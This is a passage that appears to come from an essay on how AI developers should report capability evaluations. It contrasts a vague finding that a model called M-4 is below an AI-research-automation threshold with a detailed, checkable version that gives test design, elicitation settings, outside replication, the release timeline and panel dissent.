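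> We tested M-4 extensively for its ability to automate AI research. It performed well on short coding tasks but less well on open-ended research problems. Based on a holistic assessment of the evidence, we conclude that M-4 does not reach our High threshold.

The second gives outsiders something to check and argue with:

> We conclude that M-4 is below our High threshold, which is the ability to do a mid-career research engineer's job without supervision. Our main test has 100 engineering problems, and an engineer who could do this job should solve about half of them. Our own mid-career engineers, with a day for each problem, solved 52. We set the cutoff at 40 and published a hash of the test plan on 12 January, before M-4 finished training. M-4 solved 19 (95% interval 13 to 28). We used a helpful-only version, our best scaffold, ten attempts per problem and up to 50 million tokens per attempt.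 Doubling the tokens from 25 million added one problem. An outside tester with its own scaffold solved 24, and we base our finding on that score. It is less than half our engineers' score and leaves a margin of 16 problems below the cutoff for better elicitation. We will reopen the finding if anyone solves 35. Staff began using M-4 on 20 February. We tested checkpoint 31 from 2 to 20 March, then trained the model further to follow instructions. On 27 March we reran the test on a helpful-only copy of the release version, which solved 20. We made our decision on 2 April and released the model on 9 April. We ran nine tests and list all the scores below. We disregarded one, on which M-4 scored above the cutoff, because the answers had leaked onto the web. An outside reviewer has the full records and agrees about the leak. The reviewer also reran three tests of its own choosing and got scores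 within two points of ours. Two of the eleven people on our review panel disagreed with our finding. They thought M-4 already did an engineer's work on long projects, which our test doesn't cover. We are building a test for such projects and will publish the result by 30 June, whatever it is.
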